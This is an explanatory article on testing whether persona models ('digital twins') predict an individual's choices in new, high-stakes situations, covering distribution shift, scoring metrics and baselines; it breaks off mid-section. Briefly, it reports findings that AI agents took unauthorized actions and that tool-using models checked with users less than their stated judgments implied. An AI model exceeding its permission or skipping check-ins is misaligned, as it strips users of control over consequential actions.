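# Testing whether a model of a person predicts that person's choices in new, high-stakes situations

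## What does it mean for a persona model to act as its human would?

A persona model is a language model conditioned on one person's data so that it answers or acts as that person would. Suppose a 74-year-old woman has written letters and emails all her adult life, and her children train a persona model on them. She then has a stroke and can no longer communicate. A surgeon offers an operation that could restore much of what she has lost but carries a one-in-ten risk of death. Her children type the surgeon's description into the model, and it predicts that she would accept. None of her letters mentions surgery, and the family has to decide how much weight to give the prediction.

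The output could also be right for a reason that has nothing to do with her. If nine in ten patients accept this operation, a program that always answers yes will be right nine times in ten without using a single letter. A test therefore has to show whether a model predicts the individual's choice or only what most people would choose.

Many studies call a persona model a digital twin. Most use it to stand in for survey respondents, but *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) also mentions negotiating, working and dating on a person's behalf. Some of those uses would involve important choices that the person's data do not cover.

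### How a person's data get into the model

Every persona model starts from a base model, a general language model not yet fitted to the person. There are three common ways to add the person's data.

Prompting puts the data in the model's input along with the question. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. They then put each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the input of a base model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) with an instruction to imitate the speaker. Peng and colleagues did the same with people's answers to more than 500 survey questions. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so the user has to supply the data each time.

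Retrieval keeps the data in a separate store and looks up relevant passages for each question. Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, built models of members of Congress from their Twitter posts. Their system converted posts and questions into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and added the member's closest earlier post to the input. This works with an archive of any size, but it depends on the search finding the right passages. If the woman's most telling letter is about her brother's last months, a search for "operation" may miss it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, identifies the retriever's quality as the method's main constraint.

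Fine-tuning changes the base model's weights by training it further on the person's data. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* describes a proposed Personalized Patient Preference Predictor (P4), which would be fine-tuned on a patient's emails, blog posts and health records to learn their treatment preferences. This kind of fine-tuning needs a lot of text from one person, costs more than the alternatives, and risks overfitting, where the model treats accidental features of the training text as the person's traits. Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned an open model on *other* participants' interviews and those participants' answers to the questions being tested. This teaches the model how interviews relate to answers in general, while the target person's own data are still supplied in the prompt.

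Neither writing a person's preferences into a model's weights nor supplying them in a prompt has clearly proved better. In *PersonaEdit* (2026), an open model with a respondent's preferences written into its weights reached 47.0 percent accuracy, while GPT-5.4 reached 51.5 percent from prompts alone. But GPT-5.4 is the stronger base model, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better. Both methods leave out a good part of the person, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin "by design a lossy representation".

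### Three things a test could aim at

"What she would do" is ambiguous, which matters because a test needs ground truth, a record of the person's own choice to compare with the model's output. The woman might refuse the operation on the day, when she is tired and frightened, but accept it after a week's thought and a talk with someone who had been through it. She might also not want a model to answer at all, because she would rather her daughter decided. So a test can target what the person would do on the day, what they would do after reflection, or what they would endorse the model doing for them, and each of these needs a different record.

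If a model is meant to predict the choice a person makes on the day, it should be judged against what the person did. It has to reproduce the effects of haste, fear and misunderstanding, and by this standard it is wrong if it chooses more sensibly than the person would have.

To find out what a person would choose after reflection, somebody has to arrange the reflection and record the result. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) shows how this can be done. Participants were offered simple rules for choosing between lotteries, for instance that whoever picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C, and decided whether each rule should choose on their behalf. About 85 percent wanted the rules. Only about 10 percent wanted deliberately perverse versions, so people were not just agreeing to anything. The participants then chose between lotteries, often broke the rules they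 had adopted, and got a chance to reconsider. In 47 percent of conflicts they changed the lottery choice, in 13 percent they gave up the rule, and in just over a third they left the contradiction in place.

That last group is a problem for anyone who wants to model the reflective self, since reflection did not produce one consistent answer to model. The 47 percent figure also looks less general now. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They found that people treat violations as mistakes for two of the six rules, but found no evidence of this for the other four, possibly because those conflicts are harder to see. The lotteries also had prizes of at most 30 dollars, so the results don't show how far reflection would change a person's choice about surgery.

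A model can also do the reflecting in the person's place. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with a hundred invented voters. In the "delegate" condition, a model predicted how each voter would vote. In the "trustee" condition, it estimated how well each outcome would serve the voter over time, and the researchers computed the vote from those estimates. On contested issues, GPT-4o's delegate votes matched the model's own default position for 63 percent of voters, while its trustee votes did so for 83 percent when weighted towards long-term interests. Averaged over the models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent. Trustee votes also moved closer to expert opinion on questions such as vaccination, but every model's default already agreed with the experts there, so a drift towards the default would produce both results. Because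 the voters were invented, the researchers could not ask them whether the trustee votes reflected their interests or substituted others.

Endorsement is different again, because people have machines do things that they would not do themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, which made lying profitable. Of those who reported their own rolls, 95 percent were honest. When a machine reported for them, the share who asked for honest reports was about 75 percent among those who had to write explicit rules, about 50 percent among those who picked example data to train the machine, and about 15 percent among those who only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The researchers' explanation is that a vague instruction lets people profit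 without spelling out the lie. Different people took part in each condition, so the experiment does not show any one person switching, but the gap is very large. A persona model that matched how people report their own rolls would almost always be honest in this task, while one that matched how they set the dial would usually cheat.

Delegation can also have the opposite effect and make people more cooperative. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), groups of six paid into a common fund that had to reach a target, or everyone would probably lose their money. The target was reached by 66.7 percent of groups playing for themselves and 87 percent of groups playing through artificial agents, but there were only 12 groups of the first kind and 15 of the second, so the difference could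 be chance.

Even someone who instructs a machine, for example by turning a dial to "profit", may not endorse what it then does. A better record would come from asking people beforehand what the model may decide and where it must stop, and asking them afterwards whether they accept what it did. Accuracy alone will not settle this, because the woman's family could predict her choice perfectly and still lack her permission to act on it. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) found that students using a general-purpose AI agent regretted its unauthorized actions rather than incorrect output. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) likewise treated how much work an AI should do and who should hold authority over consequential decisions as separate questions.

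*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes the medical standard for such cases, substituted judgment, under which a relative or other surrogate should make the decision the patient would have made if able. The standard does not specify whether this is the decision the patient would make while frightened or after a week to think.

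### Outside the training distribution

A case is outside a persona model's training distribution when it is unlike the cases in the person's data. The term comes from machine learning, but it applies equally to a prompted model, which receives the person's data in its input and isn't trained on them. It helps to distinguish five kinds of novelty.

| Kind of novelty | What the woman's letters contain | What the model has to predict |
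|---|---|---|
| New question on a familiar topic | Opinions on several treatments her friends had | Her opinion of another treatment |
| New topic | Family, money, politics | Any medical choice |
| Later time | Letters up to the age of 70 | A choice at 74 |
| Real stakes | Remarks on what she would do if she fell ill | A choice she may die of |
| Action instead of words | Opinions about operations | Signing or refusing the consent form |

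Most existing tests sit near the top of this table. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) observes that benchmarks mainly establish how well a model predicts held-out responses, which are answers the person gave but the researchers kept from the model. A held-out question can be very similar to the ones the model was given. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) used a stricter test than most, with 30 new respondents and 20 new products, but it covered only a single task about prices. The paper therefore makes no claim about other topics or question formats. Peng and colleagues went further and invited people whose survey answers they already held to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods.

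People's answers can change over time even when nothing else does. When Park and colleagues' participants retook a general social survey after two weeks, they repeated 79.5 percent of their own answers. The effects of stakes and action are harder to study separately, because a choice with real consequences is usually also an act. Park and colleagues also tested games played for real money, but the interviews and surveys that had improved predictions of attitudes did not improve predictions in these games.

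A model's words and actions can also differ. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared how ten language models judged a proposed action with how they behaved when carrying out the task with tools. All ten stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out the task. These were general assistants rather than persona models, but the result is a reason not to let a model act after testing it only by interview.

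### A new situation or a changed response

The five kinds of novelty involve two ways a prediction can go wrong. The person's data reflect how often each situation *x* came up, P(*x*), and how the person tends to respond in each, P(*y*|*x*), where *y* is the response. A prediction can go wrong because either of these distributions can change.

Statisticians call it covariate shift when only the situations change. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons. The pictures look different, but what makes something a cat is the same. In the woman's case, this would mean that she weighs risk against independence as she always has, but has never had to do it about surgery. Her letters about money or travel might then contain enough for the model to predict her choice, if it can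 generalize from them to surgery.

Concept shift is a change in how a person responds to the same situation. Suppose the woman always turned down anything with more than a one-in-fifty chance of serious harm, but since the stroke would accept a one-in-five chance. A model that learned her old threshold perfectly will now be wrong because of it. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest kind of shift for any system that learns from examples, and points out that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind.

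The line between the two shifts depends partly on how much the description of the situation includes. If *x* includes the fact that she has had a stroke, her new tolerance for risk may be part of a rule she always had, to be cautious when well and bold when she has little left to lose. Nobody could infer that rule from letters she wrote in good health. The same problem arises in the mathematics. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that when the new situations lie outside the range of the old ones, the usual measure of how far the response has changed is ill-defined and impossible to estimate. The paper offers a better-behaved measure that can be estimated from samples, but this requires samples of the person's responses in the new setting, and there are none for the operation.

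### Testing a choice that nobody can observe

High-stakes choices are rare, and many are made only once, so nobody can check whether the person would choose the same way again. We also learn very little about a model from a single outcome. If the model gives a 70 percent chance that the woman accepts, neither a yes nor a no would show that figure to be wrong, and a coin flip would have had a 50 percent chance of guessing her answer.

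Sometimes a person's actual choice cannot be observed. Shalowitz and colleagues note that there is no way to determine what treatment patients want at the time they are incapacitated, so researchers who check relatives' predictions use hypothetical scenarios. For example, a patient who is still competent says whether they would want to be revived if they were in a coma and could not breathe without a machine, and the relative tries to guess the answer. Anyone testing a persona model for the same purpose faces the same limit.

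Validation then has to rest on nearby cases, plus an argument that the result carries over to the case that matters. That argument has to address each kind of novelty that separates them. A scenario about a coma matches the topic, but the patient answers it earlier, in words, and with nothing at stake, so predicting such answers well leaves three of the five gaps untested. Evidence about those gaps can come from other patients, if researchers can find out how often people do what they said they would. Some may also come from the woman's own papers, if she wrote about a hard decision before she made it and the family knows what she did.

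## How should agreement between a model and a person be scored?

A test on nearby cases produces a person's answers and a model's predictions of them, and how well the two match depends on the score. Twin-2K-500, a public dataset, holds the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 survey questions. The team that collected them built persona models of these people and reported that the models reproduced their answers about 88 percent as accurately as the people themselves did. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the funhouse-mirrors paper, tested models of the same people in new studies and found only a weak correlation between predictions and answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) attributes the disagreement between these results to how they were scored. The first team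 averaged accuracy over answers, and a model can do well on that average without distinguishing one person from another.

### Matches and errors

Exact-match accuracy is the share of answers that the model gets exactly right:

exact-match accuracy = number of matching answers ÷ number of answers

It suits questions with a few separate options, such as whether to accept an operation. On a scale from 0 to 100 it makes less sense, because a miss by one point counts the same as a miss by ninety. Researchers therefore usually score scales by the size of the error. If *y* is the person's answer and *m* the model's prediction, the score is

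1 − (mean of |*m* − *y*|) ÷ (range of the scale)

A model that is off by 12 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, scores 88 percent.

Both scores are well above zero even for a predictor with no information about any individual. In the survey that Park and colleagues used, random guessing matched 35 percent of answers, and giving everyone the sample's most common answer matched 59.3 percent. On the error-based score, random answers got 62.9 percent in Peng and colleagues' studies, while their persona models got 74.8 percent. A program that always picks the midpoint of a scale would get 75 percent on this score if people's answers were spread evenly, because it would be off by a quarter of the scale on average. If answers bunch around one value, always predicting that value scores even higher.

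The model should therefore be compared with a good guess that ignores the individual. One such guess is the item-mean baseline, which predicts the average human answer to the question for every person. It isn't always the hardest baseline to beat, because the best single guess for everybody is the most common answer if the score counts exact matches, the median if it averages absolute errors, and the mean if it averages squared errors.

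### A worked example

Suppose three people rate two items, A and B, from 0 to 100. The average rating is 80 for A and 20 for B, so the item-mean baseline predicts 80 and 20 for everyone. A persona model makes different predictions for each person, but they are always 12 points too low on A and 12 points too high on B.

| | A: answer | A: baseline | A: model | B: answer | B: baseline | B: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
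| Ana | 80 | 80 | 68 | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| Ben | 70 | 80 | 58 | 30 | 20 | 42 |
| Cleo | 90 | 80 | 78 | 10 | 20 | 22 |

The baseline is exactly right on both answers for Ana and off by 10 points on each of the other four. Its mean error is 6.7 points, so it scores 93.3 percent. The model is off by 12 points on all six answers and scores 88 percent. Exact matching widens the gap, because the baseline gets two of the six answers right and the model gets none.

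But only the model's predictions distinguish between the individuals. They rank Cleo above Ana and Ana above Ben on item A, and the reverse on item B, which matches the order of the three people's actual answers. The baseline makes the same predictions for all three.

Whether the baseline or the model is better depends on the use. The baseline is better for estimating the average rating of A, since the model is 12 points off. Only the model can help predict whether Cleo likes A more than Ben does. The model's error is also much easier to fix, because the tester could measure it from a few people's real answers and subtract it, whereas no such correction would make the baseline show individual differences.

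### Correlation across questions and across people

Correlation leaves constant errors out of account. It measures whether high predictions go with high answers:

*r* = Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)(*m* − *m̄*) ÷ √[Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)² × Σ(*m* − *m̄*)²]

The bars stand for averages, and *r* ranges from −1 to 1. The formula gives two very different scores, depending on whether the sums are over questions or over people.

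Summing over questions for one person tests whether the model predicts which things Ben rates high and which he rates low. But almost everybody rates A above B, so the item means predict this too. In the example, the baseline and the model both get a correlation of 1 for every person (with two items, it can only be 1 or −1). Similarly, when Ahn and colleagues calculated this correlation for 1,567 people in the new studies, it averaged 0.350 for the persona model and 0.415 for a predictor that used only the mean of everyone else's answers.

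Calculating the correlation across people, one item at a time, removes the problem because the item mean is then constant and drops out. The model in the example gets a correlation of 1 on each item. The baseline's correlation is undefined because it predicts the same answer for everyone. In real studies this correlation is usually low, with averages from about 0.03 to 0.29 in the work that Ahn and colleagues cite.

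Two models can swap ranks depending on whether the correlation is calculated across games for each person or across people within each game. In Park and colleagues' economic games, the correlation across games for each person was 0.56 for a model with only demographic data and 0.45 for a model with interviews and surveys. Across people within each game, the figures were 0.04 and 0.11. The first score mostly reflects which games draw larger amounts from everyone. On the second, the interviews and surveys helped a little, but both models remained far below the 0.44 correlation between people's original choices and their choices when they played again.

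Correlation across people has its own weakness, because it doesn't measure how close predictions are to people's actual answers. A model that predicted 50.0 for Ana, 49.9 for Ben and 50.1 for Cleo on item A would get a perfect correlation, although it is far off for all of them. Correlation can therefore change a lot while accuracy barely changes. For one question in Peng and colleagues' studies, about lack of control, replacing demographic data with a person's full survey record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but raised accuracy only from 89.2 to 90.7 percent. Predictions from demographic data were already within about a tenth of the scale on average, so accuracy had little room to improve.

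This correlation also requires many people's answers to the same question, so a tester cannot calculate it for the woman with the stroke alone. Even a test of her model against her own past answers requires other people's answers, because without them the tester cannot know what was unusual about hers.

### Scoring stated probabilities

A model can also state how likely each answer is. The usual score for this is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no choice it is

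Brier score = mean of (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability of a yes and *o* is 1 if the person says yes and 0 if not. Lower is better. For questions with more options, one adds up the squared differences over all the options. If the woman's model gives a 70 percent chance that she accepts the operation, it gets 0.09 if she accepts and 0.49 if she refuses.

Over many cases, honest probabilities get a better Brier score, meaning a lower one, than overconfident forecasts. If 70 percent of people in a group say yes, forecasting 70 percent for each of them gives an average score of 0.21, while forecasting 100 percent gives 0.30. Exact-match accuracy is the same for both forecasts because both predict yes.

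The difference between scoring yes-or-no predictions and scoring probabilities matters most when nearly everyone chooses the same thing. Suppose 90 of 100 patients accept an operation. A forecaster who knows only this figure gives each patient a 90 percent chance of accepting, and gets a Brier score of 0.09. A persona model gives 80 of the patients a 100 percent chance, and all of them accept. It gives the other 20 a 50 percent chance, and half of them accept. If we convert both sets of forecasts to yes or no, counting 50 percent as yes, each is right for 90 patients. But the model has the better Brier score, 0.05, and a doctor can use its forecasts to identify the 20 patients who need a longer conversation.

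Researchers express the improvement as a skill score:

Brier skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ reference forecast's Brier score)

The skill score here is 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.09, or 0.44. Both forecasters in the example are calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as they predict. Calibration is desirable, but a forecast that gives everyone the average probability can be perfectly calibrated. Park and colleagues found good calibration both in models with only demographic data and in models with interviews and surveys, although their skill scores were 0.03 and 0.28 respectively.

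### The parts of an answer

To measure how much of the individual a model predicts, one first has to know how much there is to predict. Ahn and colleagues split each answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The deviation is the difference between a person's answer to a question and the item mean, which is the average answer to that question. It has three parts. The person signal is the person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others. The person-by-item signal is the stable part specific to this person and question. Noise is the part that changes when the person answers again.

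In the example, Ben is 10 points below the mean on A and 10 points above it on B. His deviations average zero, so he has no general tendency to answer above or below the mean. If he would give the same answers again, his deviations are entirely person-by-item signal. Similarly, the woman might accept treatment about as readily as most people and still feel strongly about this particular operation.

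One answer per person isn't enough to separate signal from noise, but two are. Suppose each deviation consists of a stable part *s* and a noise part *e*, and the noise on one occasion has nothing to do with the noise on the next. Then the two deviations have only *s* in common, and the correlation between them is

Var(*s*) ÷ [Var(*s*) + Var(*e*)]

which is the stable share of the variance. In Twin-2K-500, participants answered some questions twice, a median of about four weeks apart. On the 49 items that Ahn and colleagues could place on a common scale, this correlation was 0.612. Stable signal therefore made up 61.2 percent of the variance in deviations, and noise 38.8 percent. A statistical model of the repeated answers divided the stable part further: 54.8 percentage points were person-by-item signal and only 6.4 were person signal. Most of what is individual in people's answers is thus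 specific to the question, and a model that learned only whether someone tends to give high or low ratings would miss nearly all of it.

Ahn and colleagues score predictions of the deviations with a measure they call de-meaned *R*². They subtract the human item mean from both the answer and the prediction, pool all people and questions, and square the correlation:

de-meaned *R*² = [correlation of (*y* − item mean) with (*m* − item mean)]²

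If noise is unrelated to the predictions, no model can score above the stable share, 61.2 percent. The item-mean baseline always predicts a deviation of zero, so it explains nothing. The persona model in the worked example scores only 32 percent even though it ranks everyone correctly, because subtracting the human mean leaves its constant errors in the predicted deviations. A variant of the measure subtracts the model's own average prediction for each item instead, and gives the example model 100 percent. The choice mattered less with the real data in Peng and colleagues' studies, where the two versions give 4.44 and 5.70 percent for the main persona model.

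### How much of the individual the models predicted

Few studies could have detected the problem. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers from January 2023 onward that proposed, used or tested language models as stand-ins for people. Of these, 52 were empirical and supported the practice. In 35 of them, the most demanding check was whether the model got averages or other group-level results right, and in 11 it was whether the model reproduced the distribution of answers. Only six compared predictions with each person's own answers to several questions. All six averaged an error or an agreement rate, and none compared the result with the item mean. The coding rule was strict, so some of the 35 papers did study personalization in other ways. The review covers the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study, but the current version reports how well predicting the most common answer would do.

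Ahn and colleagues then rescored published persona models on four datasets: Peng and colleagues' studies, Twin-2K-500, a 2016 US election survey, and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. For SocSci210, they used experiments that were not in the model's training data.

| Dataset | Persona model | Model's accuracy (%) | Item-mean baseline's accuracy (%) | De-meaned *R*² (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
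| Peng and colleagues' studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3 |
| 2016 election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8 |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8 |

The definition of accuracy differs between datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The baseline was more accurate than the models in every row, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. The models explained between 1.8 and 10.8 percent of the variance in deviations. The 10.8 percent figure comes from a survey with only four suitable questions, and two of them, on party and ideology, provided nearly all of the signal.

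One objection is that the item-mean baseline has an unfair advantage, because it uses other people's answers to the same question, which the persona models never received. One group whose work Ahn and colleagues discuss left out such baselines for this reason. The objection is sound if the aim is to estimate public opinion on a question that nobody has asked. It is weaker if the claim is that a model reproduces a particular person, because the baseline then shows how much accuracy is possible without any information about that person. De-meaned *R*² avoids the problem because it neither rewards a model for matching item means nor penalizes it for lacking other people's answers.

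Noise does not explain the poor results either. In Twin-2K-500, the model's 5.3 percent is less than a tenth of the 61.2 percent that could be predicted. The model recovered about a third of the small person signal, but only a tenth of the much larger person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent of the person-by-item signal.

The average combines very different results for different kinds of question. The person-by-item signal that the model recovered was 13.4 percentage points of the variance in deviations on ten items that asked whether participants themselves supported various policies. It was 1.5 points on ten items that asked them to estimate public support for the same policies, and 0.4 on the other 29 items. Those 29 items had nearly as much stable person-by-item variance to recover, at 49.7 percent against 55.7 percent for the policy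 items. A likely reason for the gap is that the survey records contained more about politics than about the other topics. If the same holds for letters, a model of the woman should predict her treatment choices better if she often wrote about illness than if she wrote only about family and money.

The records contained some predictive information that the persona models missed. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical method, to the same records. Its de-meaned *R*² was 15.4 percent in Twin-2K-500, about three times the persona models' figure, and 9.0 percent in Peng and colleagues' studies, about twice their figure. But the regression was fitted using other participants' answers to each target question, and extracting the additional information may require such answers.

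In Peng and colleagues' studies, adding data about the person raised de-meaned *R*² from 0.1 percent with no personal data to 2.2 percent with demographics and 4.4 percent with the full record. Swapping GPT-4.1 for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve it. These are no longer the strongest models, and the results do not show how a late-2026 model would do with the same records. In Park and colleagues' survey, however, a Claude Opus 5.5 model given interviews and other survey answers beat the most common answer by more than 13 points. The low figures apply to particular models, records and questions, and are not a limit on persona models in general.

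### Fine-tuning for the wrong target

Persona models tend to give answers that vary too little from person to person. Ahn and colleagues found that fine-tuning can correct this while making individual predictions worse. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the untuned model's predictions for a typical question had 63 percent of the spread of human answers. Fine-tuning on participants' earlier answers raised this to 93 percent, but the recovered person-by-item signal fell from 4.3 to 1.7 points, and the average gap between the model's and the human item means grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points. In Twin-2K-500, the recovered signal fell from 5.7 to 0.5 points.

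Adding random noise to a model's predictions widens their spread, so their overall distribution can match that of people's real answers even when the unusual answers are predicted for the wrong people.

Ahn and colleagues used SocSci210 to check whether the benefits of fine-tuning carried over to new experiments. One fine-tuned model had a de-meaned *R*² of 7.6 percent on the 170 experiments in its training data and 0.7 percent on the 40 others. An untuned GPT-4o-mini had 1.8 percent on those 40. Fine-tuning did improve Park and colleagues' individual predictions, but their training data included the test questions. A tester should therefore report results separately for questions that appeared in training, even if the people being predicted did not.

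### Giving the predictions to the wrong people

To check whether a model's predictions depend on the right person's data, the tester can give each prediction to somebody else, leave the human answers where they are, and recalculate the score. If Ben and Cleo swap predictions in the worked example, the model's accuracy only drops from 88 to 82.7 percent, but its correlation across people goes from 1 to −1. The baseline's score stays the same because it makes the same prediction for everyone. Swapping also leaves the average and spread of the predictions unchanged, which is why a model can match the average and spread of people's answers without predicting any individual.

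Ahn and colleagues ran this reassignment test 10,000 times on Peng and colleagues' studies, swapping predictions only between people in the same study. De-meaned *R*² was 4.44 percent with the correct pairing and at most 0.036 percent with the reassigned predictions, so the signal is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

A model can pass this test without predicting individuals well. With more than 100,000 pairs of answers and predictions, even a very weak signal will be distinguishable from chance. A random swap also often gives a young Democrat's predictions to an old Republican, so a model that used only demographic data could pass. Demographics alone produced about half of the 4.44 percent. A stricter test would swap predictions only between people of the same age, sex, education and politics, which would show whether the model had learned anything about a person beyond those traits.

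### Repeating an answer and predicting one

It seems unfair to expect a model to match an answer that the person would change two weeks later. Many studies therefore divide by test-retest agreement:

normalized accuracy = model's accuracy ÷ people's agreement with their own earlier answers

Park and colleagues' best prompted model has a normalized accuracy of 72.8 ÷ 79.5, or 92 percent. This does not mean that the model captures 92 percent of the person. In Twin-2K-500, Ahn and colleagues calculated a normalized accuracy of 92.6 percent for the item-mean baseline, which captures nothing specific to the person, and 89.0 percent for the persona model.

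A better scale starts at the baseline:

(model − baseline) ÷ (retest − baseline)

Park and colleagues' model closes about two thirds of the gap between the score from always guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people repeat their own answers. The Twin-2K-500 model scores lower than always guessing the most common answer.

Retest agreement still helps show where an error comes from. Park and colleagues' models were least accurate for people with the least education and the lowest incomes, but these people's own answers also changed the most over two weeks. Without the retest, the whole difference would have looked like the models' error.

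A model can exceed the benchmark set by a person's own consistency. Suppose a man says yes to some question 80 percent of the time, independently on each occasion. His two answers agree when both are yes or both are no, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time. A model that always predicts yes is right 80 percent of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 80/68, or 118 percent. The man's earlier answer contains the noise of the day he gave it, while a model that had learned his underlying tendency would be free of that noise. Similarly, in Twin-2K-500, people's earlier answers correlate with their later ones at 0.612, so they explain about 37 percent (0.612²) of the variance in deviations. A perfect predictor of the stable signal would explain 61.2 percent.

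Retest agreement can also be too high. People may remember what they said two weeks ago and repeat it to be consistent. Park and colleagues compared their retest with published reliability estimates from surveys spaced two years apart. Their participants were more consistent on 108 of 131 questions, and the researchers suggest memory as one possible reason. Two weeks is also much shorter than the years between the woman's last letters and her operation.

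Repeating an answer is a different task from predicting one. A person who answers again has already thought about the question and settled on an answer, while a persona model has to infer the answer from other material. For the woman with the stroke, a fairer human comparison would be a relative's guess at what she would choose, or her own forecast made while she was in good health.

Spearman's correction for unreliability is a related adjustment for correlations. It divides the correlation by the square root of the product of two reliabilities, the person's consistency and the model's consistency across two runs. For Park and colleagues' best prompted model, this raises the correlation on ordered survey questions from 0.64 to 0.74. The corrected figure estimates how well the predictions track people's stable views. The uncorrected figure is the relevant one for anyone acting on a single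 prediction, because the choice they are trying to predict will include the noise.

### Choosing a score

| What the tester wants to know | Score | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| What people answer on average | Gap between the model's item means and the human ones | An existing survey with the same question |
| How much answers differ in a population | Spread and shape of the distribution | A second sample of people |
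| Which of several things one person prefers | Correlation across questions for that person | The same correlation for the item means |
| Who rates one thing higher than others do | Correlation across people for that question | A model with only demographic data |
| How much of the individual the model predicts | De-meaned *R*² or recovered person-by-item signal | The stable share from repeated answers |
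| How close a prediction is to the person's answer | Exact-match accuracy or mean absolute error | The best single answer for everyone |
| Whether to rely on a stated probability | Brier skill score | The share of people who choose each option |

The woman's family wants to know how closely the prediction matches her own choice and how far to rely on its probability. To judge either, they need to know how often patients in general make each choice. They learn most from the prediction when it differs from the most common choice, and a tester can score those cases separately. Park and colleagues compared their best prompted model with a version that had no personal data. When the two gave different answers, the model with personal data matched the person 67 percent of the time, and the version without it matched at most 25 percent of the time. These were survey questions with nothing at stake,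 but a tester can make the same comparison for any set of choices if they know what most people choose.

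## How well do models predict people's answers to survey questions and experiments?

Two large studies have compared persona models with the people they represent, answer by answer, and their results seem to contradict each other. Park and colleagues found that giving models a person's interviews and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of a generic guess and the consistency with which people repeat their own answers. In the version of their study that *Science Advances* published in September 2026, Peng and colleagues found that models given more than 500 of a person's answers were no more accurate than models given 14 demographic facts. Both studies followed earlier work that used language models to imitate groups, which is an easier task.

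### Simulated groups

Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, proposed using language models to simulate survey samples. The researcher gives the model a short description of a respondent and asks for that respondent's answers. Park and colleagues used this approach with descriptions covering ideology, party, race, gender and age. One begins: "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican." Researchers can combine the answers from many such descriptions into a simulated sample and compare its results with those of a real survey.

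Two people who share all five traits get the same description, so the model cannot distinguish them. This doesn't matter for estimating public opinion, but simulated samples also differ from real ones as groups. Park and colleagues measured eight differences reported in earlier research. They compared models given only demographic data, models given a full interview and survey answers, and the 1,052 people themselves.

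| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the average answer to a question, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Distance between distributions, in answer options | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average strength of the correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of all variation that lies along a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
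| Average strength of the correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Excess of self-interested choices in money games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

The first three rows treat each question separately. The demographic models' answers were too similar from person to person. On three questions, about happiness, income and spending on roads, they gave the same answer for all 1,052 people.

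The next three rows show how consistent answers to different questions are with one another, which psychologists also check when they validate a questionnaire. The simulated people held the views that went with their ideology far more reliably than real people do. Plenty of real conservatives, for example, hold some liberal views. The models' answers were also more consistent than the participants' on a personality test. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to questions about the same trait agree, was 0.84 for the participants and between 0.90 and 0.92 for models with interviews, surveys or both.

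Any good predictor would show some of this excess order, because its predictions leave out the noise in people's answers. As a comparison, Park and colleagues trained a conventional statistical classifier on the survey data. Correlations between its predictions for different questions were 1.45 times as strong as in the human data. The ratio was 1.74 for the models with interviews and surveys, so the missing noise explains a good part of their excess order. It explains much less for the demographic models, which had a ratio of 2.83.

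Across the eight measures, rich personal data closed a median of 53.5 percent of the gap between the demographic models and people. A newer base model doesn't necessarily bring the spread of answers closer to that of people. The spread of the demographic models' answers was 94 percent of the human spread with GPT-4o and 70 percent with the newer Claude Opus 5.5, although Opus predicted individuals better.

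### Why a matching average does not validate a model of one person

A simulated sample might match the real one on every measure in the table and still be useless for predicting any particular member of it, because predictions can be assigned to the wrong people without changing the group's results. Park and colleagues' data contain a real example, in which the "model" is an older survey.

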